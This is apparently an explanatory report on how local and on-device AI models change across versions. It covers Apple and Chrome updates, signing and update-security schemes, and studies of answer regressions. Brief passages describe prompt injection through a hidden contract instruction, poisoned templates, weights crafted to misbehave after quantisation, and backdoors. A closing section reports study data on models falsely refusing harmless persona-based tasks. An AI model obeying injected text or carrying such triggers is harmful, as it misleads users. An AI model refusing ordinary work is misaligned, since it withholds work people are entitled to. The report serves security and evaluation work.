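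In June 2026 a developer asked Apple how an app could tell which model was active and whether it could pin one. An Apple engineer replied in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* that there was "currently no pinning or model version retrieval API". The engineer recommended Apple's Evaluations framework, a tool for testing an app's AI features, to catch any loss of quality after an update.

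Version 27 soon made the system version a less reliable guide to the model. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17 Pro*, a developer described running the same 50 tasks on two phones with the same test version of iOS 27. The app, prompt and data were identical:

| | iPhone 16 | iPhone 17 Pro Max |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 30 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
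| Tool calls in total | 222 | 67 |
| Average tool calls per task | 4.44 | 1.34 |
| Verified outputs | 75.1% | 91.0% |

An Apple employee confirmed that the phones were running different models. The iPhone 16 had one with about 3 billion weights, and the iPhone 17 Pro Max had one with 20 billion, only some of which it uses at a time. Before version 27, all compatible devices had used an earlier model with 3 billion weights. The same system update therefore gave some users a new model of similar size and others a much larger one.

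The figures come from one developer's app on unfinished software. The larger model could also hold twice as much text, which may explain part of the difference, since many tasks on the iPhone 16 failed when they ran out of room. But that would not explain why the iPhone 16 made so many more tool calls.

The employee also pointed to "SystemLanguageModel.variant", a new property in iOS 27 that lets an app identify the model but not choose or keep one. This fills part of the gap that the engineer described in June. In the developer's test, the property returned names for the two variants, not exact version numbers, so it might not reveal a later update to the same variant.

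Developers could train an adapter for their app, but had to retrain it whenever Apple changed the system model. When a developer asked in *Adapter Training Toolkit* for tools to do this for version 27, an Apple employee replied that the company no longer supported adapters. Developers who used one to match a firm's house style now have to do so through prompts or use a different model.

### The case for and against automatic replacement

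Automatic updates let a company correct a faulty model on every machine. One known problem is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in the text it is processing. For example, somebody could hide a line in a contract telling the model to leave out the penalty clause. A member of Chrome's AI team wrote on domenic.me that Chrome had some weaknesses of this kind and was working on them. If websites could keep using old models, some of their users would remain exposed to the old weaknesses. The company also has less testing and maintenance to do if it supports only the current version.

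In April 2026, Bogadi asked the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, to approve an interface that lets any web page send instructions to the browser's model (*Intent to Ship*, 2026). In the discussion that followed, Reilly Grant of Google defended the principle that "The browser picks the model", because users would have to download and store many large files if every website chose its own. Grant also worried that websites would check for particular version numbers rather than for what the model can do. Sites already check browser versions this way, which can shut out users whose browser would have worked.

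Alex Russell, who works on Edge, objected that websites could suffer "serious application breakage" if an important function depended on a model without a version. The member of Chrome's AI team had raised the same concern, asking whether a site built for Gemini Nano 2 would break when Chrome moved to Nano 3. Web developers are used to more stability. Ellis, who asked about Chrome's versions in 2025, teaches with web pages that, for example, still load a software library version from about five years earlier.

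How much this matters depends on how sensitive applications are to a change of model. Rick Byers, one of the people who approve new features for Chromium, compared such changes to differences in speed between browsers, which most sites tolerate, but admitted that the comparison could be wrong. There was little evidence either way. Google had already replaced Nano 2 with Nano 3 during a public trial, but Grant wrote that the number of users was still quite small and that a change after the launch would provide better feedback. Russell asked why Google could not test the next change in the trial too. Google released the interface in Chrome 148 in May, and Russell said that Edge would leave it switched off for now.

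Later that month Byers and the other approvers asked the Chrome team for an open set of tests and for reports of any problems that followed a model update. They also said they were willing to accept more broken sites if a change made browsers more alike. In June PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that an experimental version of Chrome could already use Gemma 4, a newer Google model, for its built-in AI features.

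The Chrome team advises developers to request answers in a fixed format, or to use the model for tasks where some variation is acceptable, such as describing images. A fixed format prevents some failures. If a contract app requires a "notice period" field, the new model has to provide one. But it can still fill in 30 days where the contract gives 90, and the app will accept the answer.

Automatic replacement is probably worthwhile for casual uses, such as rewording an email, because the user reads the result before sending it. It is less suitable for an office where staff rely on hundreds of summaries that nobody checks against the originals. Such an office would benefit from advance notice and a period in which both models were available, and neither would require Google, Microsoft or Apple to support old models indefinitely. The companies could also give administrators a version and a date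 without exposing them to web pages, so Grant's concern about websites checking version numbers is no reason to withhold that information from administrators.

Developers who need a model that doesn't change can supply their own. Websites can run one in the browser through lower-level interfaces, and Apple's framework has accepted other local models since version 27. The user then has to download and store another large file, and the developer becomes responsible for fixing the model's faults.

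## What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

Anyone who supplies their own model also has to make sure the right file arrives. Digests, signatures and provenance records each rule out some of the ways the wrong file could get onto the machine.

### What a digest shows

SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db32271fe25. The two texts differ by a single bit, but a change like this flips about half the bits of the digest on average.

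Finding any two files that share a digest would take roughly 2^128 attempts, so it is much easier for an attacker to change the digest that the administrator checks the file against. Publishers often put the digest on the same page as the download. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can upload a different model and replace the digest with the new file's, and the administrator's check will still succeed.

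A digest published beside the file detects a damaged download, but not an attacker who controls the page. To detect the attacker, the administrator needs a digest from somewhere else, such as a colleague's record of an earlier download. Even then, a match only shows that the file is the same as before. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a recorded digest can't show whether the bytes were ever the right ones. If an office pins a model that was already malicious, the digest will match every time the system starts.

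### How the OpenSSF format signs a model

To sign a file, the publisher uses a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but can't use that key to make a new one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works as follows:

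1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the model's folder. It uses SHA-256 by default and can split very large files into pieces to work faster.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so the signature covers every digest on the list.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a small separate file and leaves the model files as they are.
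5. The user's program checks the signature and confirms that it belongs to the signer the user expects.
6. It computes the digests of the files on disk again and compares them with the manifest. Verification succeeds only if they all match.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing an IBM model and then deleting its configuration file. Verification fails, although the weights are unchanged.

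Step 5 needs the most care, because an attacker can make a valid signature with their own key. The user has to tell the program whose signature to accept. If the user copies the signer's name from the attacker's download page, the attacker's model will pass the check.

The program also ignores files belonging to the version-control system Git by default, and users can exclude others, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation of the software library for this format. Anyone can change an ignored file without affecting the result. The library stops with an error if it finds a link in place of a file, unless the user allows links. The "snapshots" folders in Hugging Face's cache consist of such links, so an administrator has to allow them to verify a model there.

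### Why one signature should cover all the files

If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the new weights with last year's tokenizer and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends one signed manifest for all the files. The old tokenizer's digest would not match the one in the new manifest.

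Signing only the weights leaves a larger gap, because an attacker can edit unsigned templates and other supporting files to change the text that reaches the model, while the weights still pass verification. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tests an attack of this kind. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but according to the paper, publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do this because they treat templates as code that they can edit at any time.

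A GGUF file avoids part of this problem, since one digest covers the weights, tokenizer, template and recommended settings. The digest doesn't cover an adapter, a separate system prompt or the options in the server's start command. An organisation can put these in one folder with the model and sign the folder, but the signature still doesn't cover the runtime and its libraries. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) raises the same objection to current methods, which check the model but not everything the machine uses to run it.

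### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

Publishers traditionally sign with the same private key for years. Users need only the public key to verify a model, even offline. But anyone who steals the private key can sign any model with signatures indistinguishable from the publisher's, and the publisher may not notice the theft for months.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses a login instead of a long-lived key:

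1. The person or automated job that signs the model logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new public key to this identity. It is valid only for long enough to sign one model.
3. The signing program signs the manifest and records the event in a public log. The log is append-only, which means that nobody can quietly remove an entry.
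4. The publisher distributes the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model.

Users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The log entry includes the time, so they can confirm the certificate was valid when the publisher signed.

Sigstore has no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's account or automated job can obtain a genuine certificate. The resulting signature appears in the public log, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the description of the signing tool, advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they did not make. Some users may already have installed the model by the time the publisher notices such a signature.

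If an attacker signs a second model under the publisher's identity, anyone who reads the log can discover it, but a user's program would accept either model. Google's argument that the log ensures every user gets exactly the same model therefore seems too strong.

Short-lived certificates also depend on correct software. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

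Neither method settles how users find out which key or identity to trust. In the mailing-list discussion *Best practices for signature verifcation*, Josefsson (2026) argues that the older system PGP at least attempts to solve this problem, despite constant difficulties, while newer tools have abandoned the attempt. Sigstore users don't need the publisher's key, but they do need to know which email address or automated job should have signed the model.

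### Who signs models today

NVIDIA is the largest adopter. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes itself in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge. The badge alone proves little to someone who already has the files, so NVIDIA explains how to verify them with the OpenSSF tool.

The instructions for checking the signature have the administrator download NVIDIA's public certificate from the same NGC service that supplies the model. An attacker who controlled the service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, just as they could replace a digest on a download page. An administrator can reduce this risk by downloading the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and keeping that copy for later checks.

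IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and tells users which signer email address to expect, but describes the feature as experimental. OpenSSF also reports a signing experiment with Kaggle, a site where people share models and datasets. The October 2025 release of the signing tool still had the label "alpha".

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers sign models, but that checking the signatures during download is still manual. An office that downloads a volunteer's GGUF file from an open site may well find no signature to check.

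### Old, withheld and mixed releases

Suppose version 6 of a contract model often leaves out the notice period, and the publisher fixes this in version 7. Both versions have valid signatures. An attacker who controls the download server can use them without forging anything:

- In a rollback attack, the server sends version 6 to an office that already has version 7.
- In a freeze attack, it keeps offering version 6, so the office never finds out about version 7.
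- In a mix-and-match attack, it combines the weights from version 7 with an adapter from version 6 that the publisher signed separately.

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a design for secure updates that grew out of research into flaws in Linux package managers. It treats the files it distributes as plain bytes, so it can deliver models as well as programs. TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes four small signed files, each with an expiry date:

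| Signed file | What it contains | Where the publisher keeps the private key |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for the other files and the number of signatures each file needs | Offline |
| Targets | The digest and size of every file on offer | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The digest of the current snapshot | Online, so that a program can sign it again regularly |

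The files also have version numbers, which the office's update program records. To stop the rollback, the program rejects version 40 of the timestamp file if it has already recorded version 41.

TUF's timestamp file expires quickly. An attacker can keep sending the same copy, but once it expires, the program can report that it may be missing updates. According to TUF's specification, the attacker can still block the download, and the aim is for the program to detect this.

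The snapshot keeps the program from mixing old and new files. If the base model and the adapter have separate targets files, the snapshot lists the current version number of each, so an old adapter's targets file won't match. Finally, the program downloads the model, stopping at the size given in the targets file, and checks the digest before anything can use the model. The size limit prevents a server from filling the disk with an endless download, which might otherwise go unnoticed because models are large.

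TUF also limits the harm from stolen keys. A publisher can require signatures from several people's keys, so stealing one isn't enough. The online timestamp key is the easiest to steal, but it can't be used to approve a new model. To replace the root keys, the publisher signs the new root file with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A machine that has missed several changes can apply them in order.

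Administrators sometimes want to go back to an older model because the new one is worse. TUF allows this because it checks the version numbers of the signed files, not the model's age. The publisher can sign a new targets file that lists the old model's digest, which an attacker can't do without the targets keys. If the publisher won't restore the old model, the office can still load its own stored copy outside the update system.

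This protection makes more work for publishers, who have to keep signing timestamps even when nothing has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this the most controversial part of the design, since it addresses a fairly narrow threat. An office that has pinned its model may not need the protection, because it has chosen not to take updates automatically. It matters more for a fleet of devices that depends on automatic updates to replace faulty models.

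### Provenance records and bills of materials

A signature on a file shows who approved it, but not how it was made. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes software registries that sign whatever a logged-in user uploads. A malicious release uploaded with a stolen access token is therefore signed just like a genuine one.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement about where a file came from. For software, it can name the source code, its exact version and the automated job that built the file. A user who accepts only releases from that job would reject one that an attacker built on a laptop. But if the attacker takes over the job, the malicious release gets a valid attestation.

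CoSAI recommends similar statements for models. A publisher could sign a statement that it made a model by a particular process from particular inputs, or that the model reached a certain score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the claim is true. Users have to decide whether to trust the signer, and can stop if a claim turns out to be false. Even a truthful test score may be a poor guide to how well the model summarises a particular office's contracts.

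An AI bill of materials lists what went into a system, such as its models, datasets and licences. CycloneDX and SPDX are two common formats. An organisation can sign the list and have a program check it before a model runs. In a worked example from *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026), a model and its bill of materials arrive on an isolated network in one signed file. The signature is valid, but the network's software blocks the model because of its licence.

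These records also help when a base model turns out to be vulnerable and an administrator needs to know which of the organisation's models come from it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that existing records only partly connect models with the versions and applications that other people build from them. The researchers had to combine several data sources to see how vulnerable models had spread. An office that keeps its own signed records can at least search those.

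### What quantisation does to the original signature

Suppose a publisher signs its full-precision weights and a volunteer converts them into a 4-bit GGUF file. The new file has a different digest, so the publisher's signature does not cover it. The volunteer can sign the new file, but this only proves that it came from the volunteer, who could have changed the weights before signing.

One way to check that a quantised file was made from the stated original weights is to repeat the quantisation and compare digests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether this was possible for the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. GGUF has no field for the build environment, which includes the compiler and the type of processor,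 and none of the repositories' description pages recorded it in full. Only 19 pages named the llama.cpp release the publisher had used.

Under the researchers' more generous rule, 148 of the 198 repositories had retrievable source weights and any calibration data they needed. The difficulty was in the quantisation step. The researchers tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories, half of them in the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M. They could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the description pages alone. After they added two missing details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs, and five matched on an Arm processor.

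The first detail is the number type of each tensor. "Q4_K_M" refers to a mixture of number types, and the publisher had stored some tensors more precisely than the standard recipe does. The finished file lists the types it uses, but someone who follows the standard recipe gets a different file.

The second detail is how the processor rounds. Quantisation involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.0100. Without the first rounding, the result is 0.00880. Such differences can change the scale of a block and therefore the stored weights. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting made the 4-bit results identical on the two kinds of processor they tested. The setting changed perplexity,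 a measure of how well a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. llama.cpp does not use this setting by default.

Many quantised files also depend on calibration data, which the quantisation program uses to identify the most important weights. The researchers recomputed one publisher's data from the same text and got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of 335 tensors in the finished model. A converter therefore has to publish the calibration file itself, not just the text, for others to reproduce the model exactly.

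Without an exact match, a verifier has to decide which differences come from tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, about two million small, evenly spread changes could go unnoticed among the differences between untampered builds. Liu and Tsai recommend that converters sign a record containing the digest of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the build environment and other parts such as the template. Independent parties could then repeat the conversion and publish whether their results match.

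Such a record would restore the link to the original weights, but would not make those weights safe. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantisation, and an honest conversion would then produce exactly the misbehaving model the attacker intended.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a broader chain of signed records. It is an Internet-Draft, one author's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not itself a standard, and the March version expired on 2 October 2026. The scheme would link records of the training data, the weights, the quantisation and the installation, then sign every answer the model produces. On a local system, a signed answer would at least show which weights produced it, so an office could find exactly when the model changed.

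Under the draft, the record for a quantised model would include the digests of the source weights, the quantised file and the conversion program, along with the error in each layer. Liu and Tsai object that the draft does not require the calibration data, and that someone on another machine cannot work out how to build an equivalent program from its digest. A small, targeted change could also stay within the permitted error. In one of their tests, such a change led a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

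### Checking the file when the model loads

A check after download shows that the right file arrived, but not that the same file is still there when the server restarts three months later. Someone may have copied another model over it, or a scheduled job may have downloaded a new one. CoSAI therefore recommends verifying a model immediately after download and again just before loading it into memory. OpenSSF advises users to check the signature each time they use the model, and *Sentry* (2025), a research system for authenticating models and datasets, similarly argues for checks at every stage.

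The second check takes time because the program has to read the whole file. At a disk speed of 500 megabytes per second, a 16-gigabyte model takes about half a minute. This is usually acceptable for a server that restarts once a week, but more of a nuisance on a laptop that loads the model many times a day.

An attacker who can write to the model's folder could replace the file after the start script computes its digest but before the runtime loads it. With llama.cpp, the risk continues after loading starts, because it memory-maps the file and the operating system may read parts of it while the model is running. An administrator can reduce the risk by storing the model in a folder that the runtime's account can read but not change. This won't stop an attacker with full control of the machine, who could also edit the start script so that every check succeeds.

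### Who holds the key on an offline machine

A machine without a network connection can verify signatures, but someone has to install the public key or certificate first. Whoever does this decides which models the machine will accept. If an employee brings a model and its certificate on the same USB drive, the machine has no independent way to detect that both are fake.

It is safer to install the public key when setting up the machine and have a different person bring the models. The organisation can also sign models with its own key. A member of staff checks the publisher's signature on a connected computer, tests the model on old contracts and then signs it for internal use. The offline machine accepts only this internal signature, which shows both that the publisher released the model and that the organisation approved it. The organisation's private key should stay off the offline machine,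 perhaps in a hardware device, which the OpenSSF tool supports.

A machine can also check Sigstore signatures offline, because the certificate and the proof of the log entry come with the model. The machine still needs Sigstore's public keys, or those of a private Sigstore service that the organisation runs. Someone has to update these keys if they change.

If someone steals a signing key and the organisation withdraws it, an offline machine will continue to accept the key until a member of staff brings the new list of trusted keys. Expiry dates limit this period, but with TUF, staff then have to bring a fresh timestamp file with each update and keep the machine's clock correct. A model that is already installed can continue to run in the meantime.

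### Threats and the checks that detect them

| Threat | Check that detects it | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged or incomplete download | Digest, even one published beside the file | Someone compares it |
| Attacker replaces the model and the digest beside it | Signature, or a digest from another source | The user already knows the right key, identity or digest |
| Attacker changes the template or settings but not the weights | Signature over the whole release | The manifest includes these files |
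| Attacker signs a model with a stolen key or account | Public log, or a rule that requires several signatures | The publisher watches the log, or the attacker has too few keys |
| Server sends an old signed version | Signed version numbers | The update program has a record of the last version it saw |
| Server withholds updates | Expiry dates | The machine's clock is right |
| Server mixes files from different releases | Signed release list | The list covers all the files |
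| Someone replaces the file after download | Second check when the model loads | The attacker can't change the checking program |
| Converter changes the weights during quantisation | Signed conversion record and an independent repeat | The conversion gives identical bytes each time |
| Publisher approves a model that is worse for the user's task | No integrity check | Someone has to test the answers |
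| Publisher approves a model that contains a backdoor | No integrity check | Tests may miss it if they don't include the input that triggers it |

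## Experiments comparing old and new model versions

Digests and signatures can't show whether a new model does its job as well as the old one. To find out, researchers give both models the same questions and compare the answers one by one. Comparing only total scores is not enough, because a new model can do better on some questions and worse on others.

### Positive and negative flips

A negative flip is a test item that the old model answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose an office tries two models on 1,000 questions:

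| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 (negative flips) |
| Old model wrong | 80 (positive flips) | 120 |

The old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 820, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. The net gain of 20 correct answers comes from 80 questions that only the new model gets right (positive flips), minus 60 that only the old model got right (negative flips). A member of staff who relied on one of those 60 answers is still worse off after the update.

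A negative flip is a question that the old model answered correctly and the new model gets wrong. Researchers calculate the negative flip rate by dividing the number of flips either by all the questions or by those the old model answered correctly. If the old model answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new model gets 60 of those wrong, the rate is 6% by the first method and 7.5% by the second. The two rates differ more when the old model is less accurate. If it had answered only 200 questions correctly, the same 60 flips would be 6% of all questions but 30% of the previously correct ones.

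The measure comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) imagined a photo software update that starts making mistakes on old pictures. They measured these new mistakes, called negative flips, as a share of all test images. In one comparison, two networks had the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but on 10.4% of the test images only one of them was right. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5.2% of images without changing accuracy.

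*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in language models that classify text, again measuring negative flips as a share of all items. Changing only the random seed in training caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of items in four tasks. On one of these tasks, moving to a larger model raised accuracy by 0.35 points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of items. Retraining itself therefore seems to cause some flips, even if the publisher has made no mistake.

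Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended the measure to models that write text and kept the same denominator. They trained a separate adapter for each task on the old and new base models. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on a multiple-choice test hardly changed (72.7% to 72.9%), but 10.3% of items were negative flips. They also had the models summarise conversations and scored each summary by the words it shared with a human-written one. The average score rose slightly, yet 49% of the summaries scored lower than before. This count includes drops too small for a reader to notice, so it does not mean that half the summaries became noticeably worse.

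Echterhoff and colleagues also counted cases where both models were wrong in different ways. Users who have learned to work around one mistake may be unprepared for a new one.

### Two updates tested on one graphics card

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with seven or eight billion weights. The set-up resembled many local installations, with models quantised to about five bits per weight and run through llama.cpp on one consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Quantisation can also change answers, but both versions in each pair used the same scheme.

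The test had 2,000 questions, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics, from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten answer options per question. Every model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which made 80,000 answers in total. Each model therefore scored from 0 to 10 on each question.

Because a score can vary by luck, Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where it helps to show whether a patient has changed by more than the measurement error:

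index = (new share correct − old share correct) ÷ standard error of the difference

To estimate the error, Cacioli repeatedly split the ten answers into two groups of five and checked how closely the groups agreed. For the Llama pair, the standard error was 0.085. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so the share of correct answers has to change by at least 0.167. If the number of correct answers to a question falls from eight to six, the index is −0.2 ÷ 0.085, or about −2.4, a reliable deterioration. A fall from eight to seven gives −1.2 and counts as no change.

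| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions that improved | 220 or 321 | 306 |
| Questions that deteriorated | 206 or 270 | 254 |
| All reliably changed questions | 426 or 591 | 560 |
| Share of the 2,000 questions ("churn") | 21.3% or 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Subject with more losses than gains | Physics | Law |

The Llama column has two sets of figures because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Cacioli gives the churn as 21.3%, or 426 questions, but elsewhere counts 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591. The larger number fits the stated method better. Cacioli reports that 56.4% of the 952 Llama questions in the main analysis, or about 537, moved by at least 0.2, and all of these should pass the threshold of 0.167. If 591 is right, the small Llama update changed slightly more of the benchmark than the larger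 Qwen update did.

Most questions did not change reliably in either pair. Many were so easy or so hard that both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Cacioli left these out of the main analysis, 1,048 for Llama and 1,348 for Qwen. Of the 652 questions that remained for Qwen, 86% changed reliably. The median shift among those was nine answers in ten, so the new model had usually switched almost completely from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

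The Llama changes are less certain, and some are probably noise. The index uses a single error estimate for all the questions in a pair, although random variation is greatest on questions that a model gets right about half the time. On such a question, the number of correct answers in ten would change by two or more about half the time, even if the model had not changed.

Cacioli also shuffled the labels "old" and "new" 1,000 times to see how many deteriorations could arise by chance. For Qwen, 95% of the shuffles produced no more than 299, and the actual number was 254. The test seems to measure whether deteriorations were unusually common, not whether the changes were real, because deciding the direction of each of 560 changes by coin toss would also give a 95% limit of about 299. The result therefore does not show that Qwen's answers were unchanged. For Llama, Cacioli compares 270 deteriorations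 with a limit of 229, which the smaller count of 206 would not have exceeded.

The two models' losses were concentrated in different subjects. Llama 3.1 gained about two physics questions for every three it lost, and Qwen 3 gained four law questions for every five it lost. Both models improved in the other three subjects. A law firm that chose Qwen 3 for its higher overall score might have got a model that was worse at law, although answering multiple-choice law questions is very different from summarising contracts.

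Benchmarks often ask each question only once, at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. When Cacioli tried this with the Llama pair, 329 questions appeared to change, but 83 of them (25%) were noise according to the index. This 25% is the share of flagged changes that were noise. Cacioli describes it as the share of unchanged questions that were wrongly flagged, which was only about 5%. The single-answer method also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed according to the index. For an office that always runs its model at a temperature of 0, however, a flip at that setting is a real change in what staff see.

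### Flip rates in six updates

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested more updates but took only one answer per question, at a temperature of 0. They divided negative flips by the number of items the old model had answered correctly. The table shows three of their six benchmarks. Each cell gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the negative flip rate.

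| Update | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MBPP (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1; 29.3% | +3.1; 2.6% | +2.8; 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6; 29.1% | +4.8; 8.1% | +2.2; 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8; 28.3% | +12.7; 23.6% | +9.4; 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2; 27.4% | +9.2; 4.2% | +8.5; 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2; 24.7% | +35.6; 4.9% | +15.0; 12.9% |

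Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor on MMLU-Pro but wrongly answered about a quarter of the questions the older model had got right. Sheng and Lu treated the sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because it was such a large step.

How serious an update's effects look can also depend on the task. Qwen 3 gave wrong answers to 29% of the MMLU-Pro questions that the older version had answered correctly, but to less than 3% of such questions in school mathematics. This may be partly because the models had to choose an option on MMLU-Pro without any working, whereas they wrote out their reasoning in mathematics. Qwen's negative flips on MMLU-Pro make up 12.2% of all items, close to the 12.7% that Cacioli found with a different method.

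Qwen 3 got some questions wrong that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 chose the blue whale, the correct answer according to the benchmark, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. In a mathematics problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen 2.5 correctly calculated that the teacher earns $7,425 a week. Qwen 3 answered $2,925, which is what the teacher would earn from one weekday and Saturday.

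Sheng and Lu then looked for signals that could identify likely flips without an answer key. One is the new model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Others measure how much the two models' probabilities differ on the same text. Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a random negative flip above a random item that did not flip, so guessing would score 0.5.

On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on questions that the old model had answered correctly, but only between 0.59 and 0.63 on the full set. In daily use, an office does not know which questions the old model answered correctly. For programs and harder mathematics, the differences between the two models more often added useful information, though not for every update. No signal was best in every case, and combining several rarely helped.

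### One prompt, several generations

Many organisations write a prompt for one model and keep it when they install the next. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested this with models that grade how well a passage answers a search query. They compared the grades with human ones on a scale from 0 to 3. One prompt asked for a grade directly. The other had the model answer a list of questions about the passage, and the researchers' program worked out the grade from the answers.

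The results for Qwen depended heavily on the prompt. The figures below are the shares of grades that matched the human grade exactly in the 2019 test set:

| Model | Direct prompt | Question-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.1% | 56.4% |

A team using the direct prompt would have got its best results by staying with Qwen 2.5, while a team using the other prompt would have got very poor results from Qwen 3 and its best from Qwen 3.5. Neither team could have predicted this from the version numbers.

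With the direct prompt, Yu and colleagues report regression rates of 6.7% from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. They describe some of their rates as shares of the older model's correct grades, but the numbers only make sense as shares of all grades. If they are shares of all grades, the gain in accuracy from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 should equal the regression rate in the reverse direction, 21.8%, minus 6.7%. The difference is 15.1 points, and Llama 3.1 was 13 points more accurate on one test set and 17 on the other. Llama 3 was right only about 23% of the time, so 6.7% of all grades is nearly 29% of its correct ones. The equivalent figure for Qwen is about 38%.

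Rolling back to Llama 3 would restore the grades that the update had made wrong, but it would lose about three times as many that the update had corrected.

### An old adapter on new weights

Replacing the base model under an existing adapter can do more damage than the update alone. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 19 people to predict how that person would tag films. They then replaced the base model, Qwen3-4B, with a later release that had the same architecture and vocabulary but different weights.

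The old adapters loaded without problems but worked less well. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and was lower for 18 of the 19 people. Of the tags that the old combination had got right, the new one changed 23%.

Larger updates are easier to notice because the old adapter doesn't fit. Qwen 3.5, for example, has fewer layers than Qwen 3 and a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens instead of 152,000. An administrator then has to train a new adapter or do without one. Using only a general adapter for the task, with no personalized training, lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points on the two Qwen updates.

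### Refusals

A model that starts refusing ordinary requests can disrupt work even if its knowledge has improved. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured false refusals in 16 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They asked the models to carry out harmless classification tasks while taking on a persona, such as a person of a particular religion. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, refusals changed in opposite directions:

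| Update | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 7B to Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 13.2% |

Gemma 2 9B hardly ever refused when it had no persona. An office that tested it with plain questions could therefore miss the problem until an application's system prompt gave the model a role. In the logic task, which involved no sensitive content, all four of these models refused less than 0.1% of the time.

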